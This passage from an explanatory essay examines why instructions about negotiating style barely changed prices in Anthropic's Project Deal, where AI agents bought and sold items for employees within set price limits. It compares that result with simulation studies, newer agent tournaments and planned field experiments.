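The employees' instructions were probably milder than the adjectives Keluskar and colleagues gave to both sides, which were closer to an instruction to refuse. One employee asked the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", which still lets it accept a reasonable price later. Few people want an agent that insults their coworkers, and one participant asked not to seem like a haggler.

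An agent in Project Deal also had less freedom over price than agents in most simulations, which let the model choose its own opening offer or decide how stubborn to be about a target. The owner had already named an asking price and a minimum, so the instruction about style could affect only where the price fell between them. If the two were $10 apart, even a very persuasive agent had little room to improve the price.

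Simulations and markets also differ in what happens after a refusal. In a two-agent simulation, both agents get nothing if one refuses to compromise. In a market with 69 agents and more than 500 items, an agent that loses one buyer can wait for another, so a style that often causes impasses prevents fewer sales. Competition between buyers can also raise a price without any skill on the seller's part. For example, several buyers bid for a lab-grown ruby that an Opus agent had listed for $60, and it sold for $65.

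The model's own habits may also have weakened the effect of the prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to forget everything it knew about negotiation, and still found that a 50-point difference in warmth or dominance changed the result of the chair negotiation by about 10 percent of the average. An effect of that size would be about $2 on a typical Project Deal item, which is too small for that study to detect reliably, so the two results are compatible.

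An agent can also follow a style closely without bargaining any differently. An employee called Rowan asked for an agent that spoke like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and got one that wiped away tears and took off its hat. The seller of the folding bicycle asked for $75, the cowboy offered $55, and they settled on $65, exactly halfway. Anthropic takes the cowboy as evidence that its agents could follow instructions about style. But the example shows only that they could follow an instruction about how to talk, while an instruction to bargain aggressively also has to change the offers.

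### Later work and the missing field experiment

Large companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan. Their records would cover far more money than Project Deal did, but would show the effect of negotiating style only if the companies randomly varied their agents' style between otherwise similar suppliers.

Newer tournaments have focused on comparing different kinds of agent. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) places nine language models of different sizes, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, in a simulated freight market alongside rule-based and trained negotiators. Each model plays for 40 simulated days in each role. The language models receive exact price limits and the full history of offers. This setup makes the comparison between models cleaner, but it does not show what effect prompting a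 model to be warm or dominant would have.

Experiments with human partners may give different results from contests between agents. MIT Sloan reports that an "extroverted" AI teammate improved the performance of Latin American workers but worsened that of East Asian workers. The task was teamwork, not bargaining, but the result suggests that a style that suits one group may put off another. The agents in the 2025 competition all ran on one model, which made them unusually uniform counterparts.

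The Program on Negotiation describes a preregistered experiment that randomly assigns people either no AI help or an AI coach that suggests messages in a particular style, such as warm or dominant. Because the researchers assign the style, a difference in results could not come from friendlier people choosing friendlier coaches. But people can ignore the suggestions, so the experiment measures the effect of offering a style more directly than the effect of using it.

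Customer satisfaction is unlikely to fill the gap. In Project Deal, 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically for the two models (4.05 and 4.06, where 4 is even-handed). If people don't notice a difference of a few dollars between models, they probably won't notice one between styles either, and a company that relied on their ratings could keep an expensive style for years.
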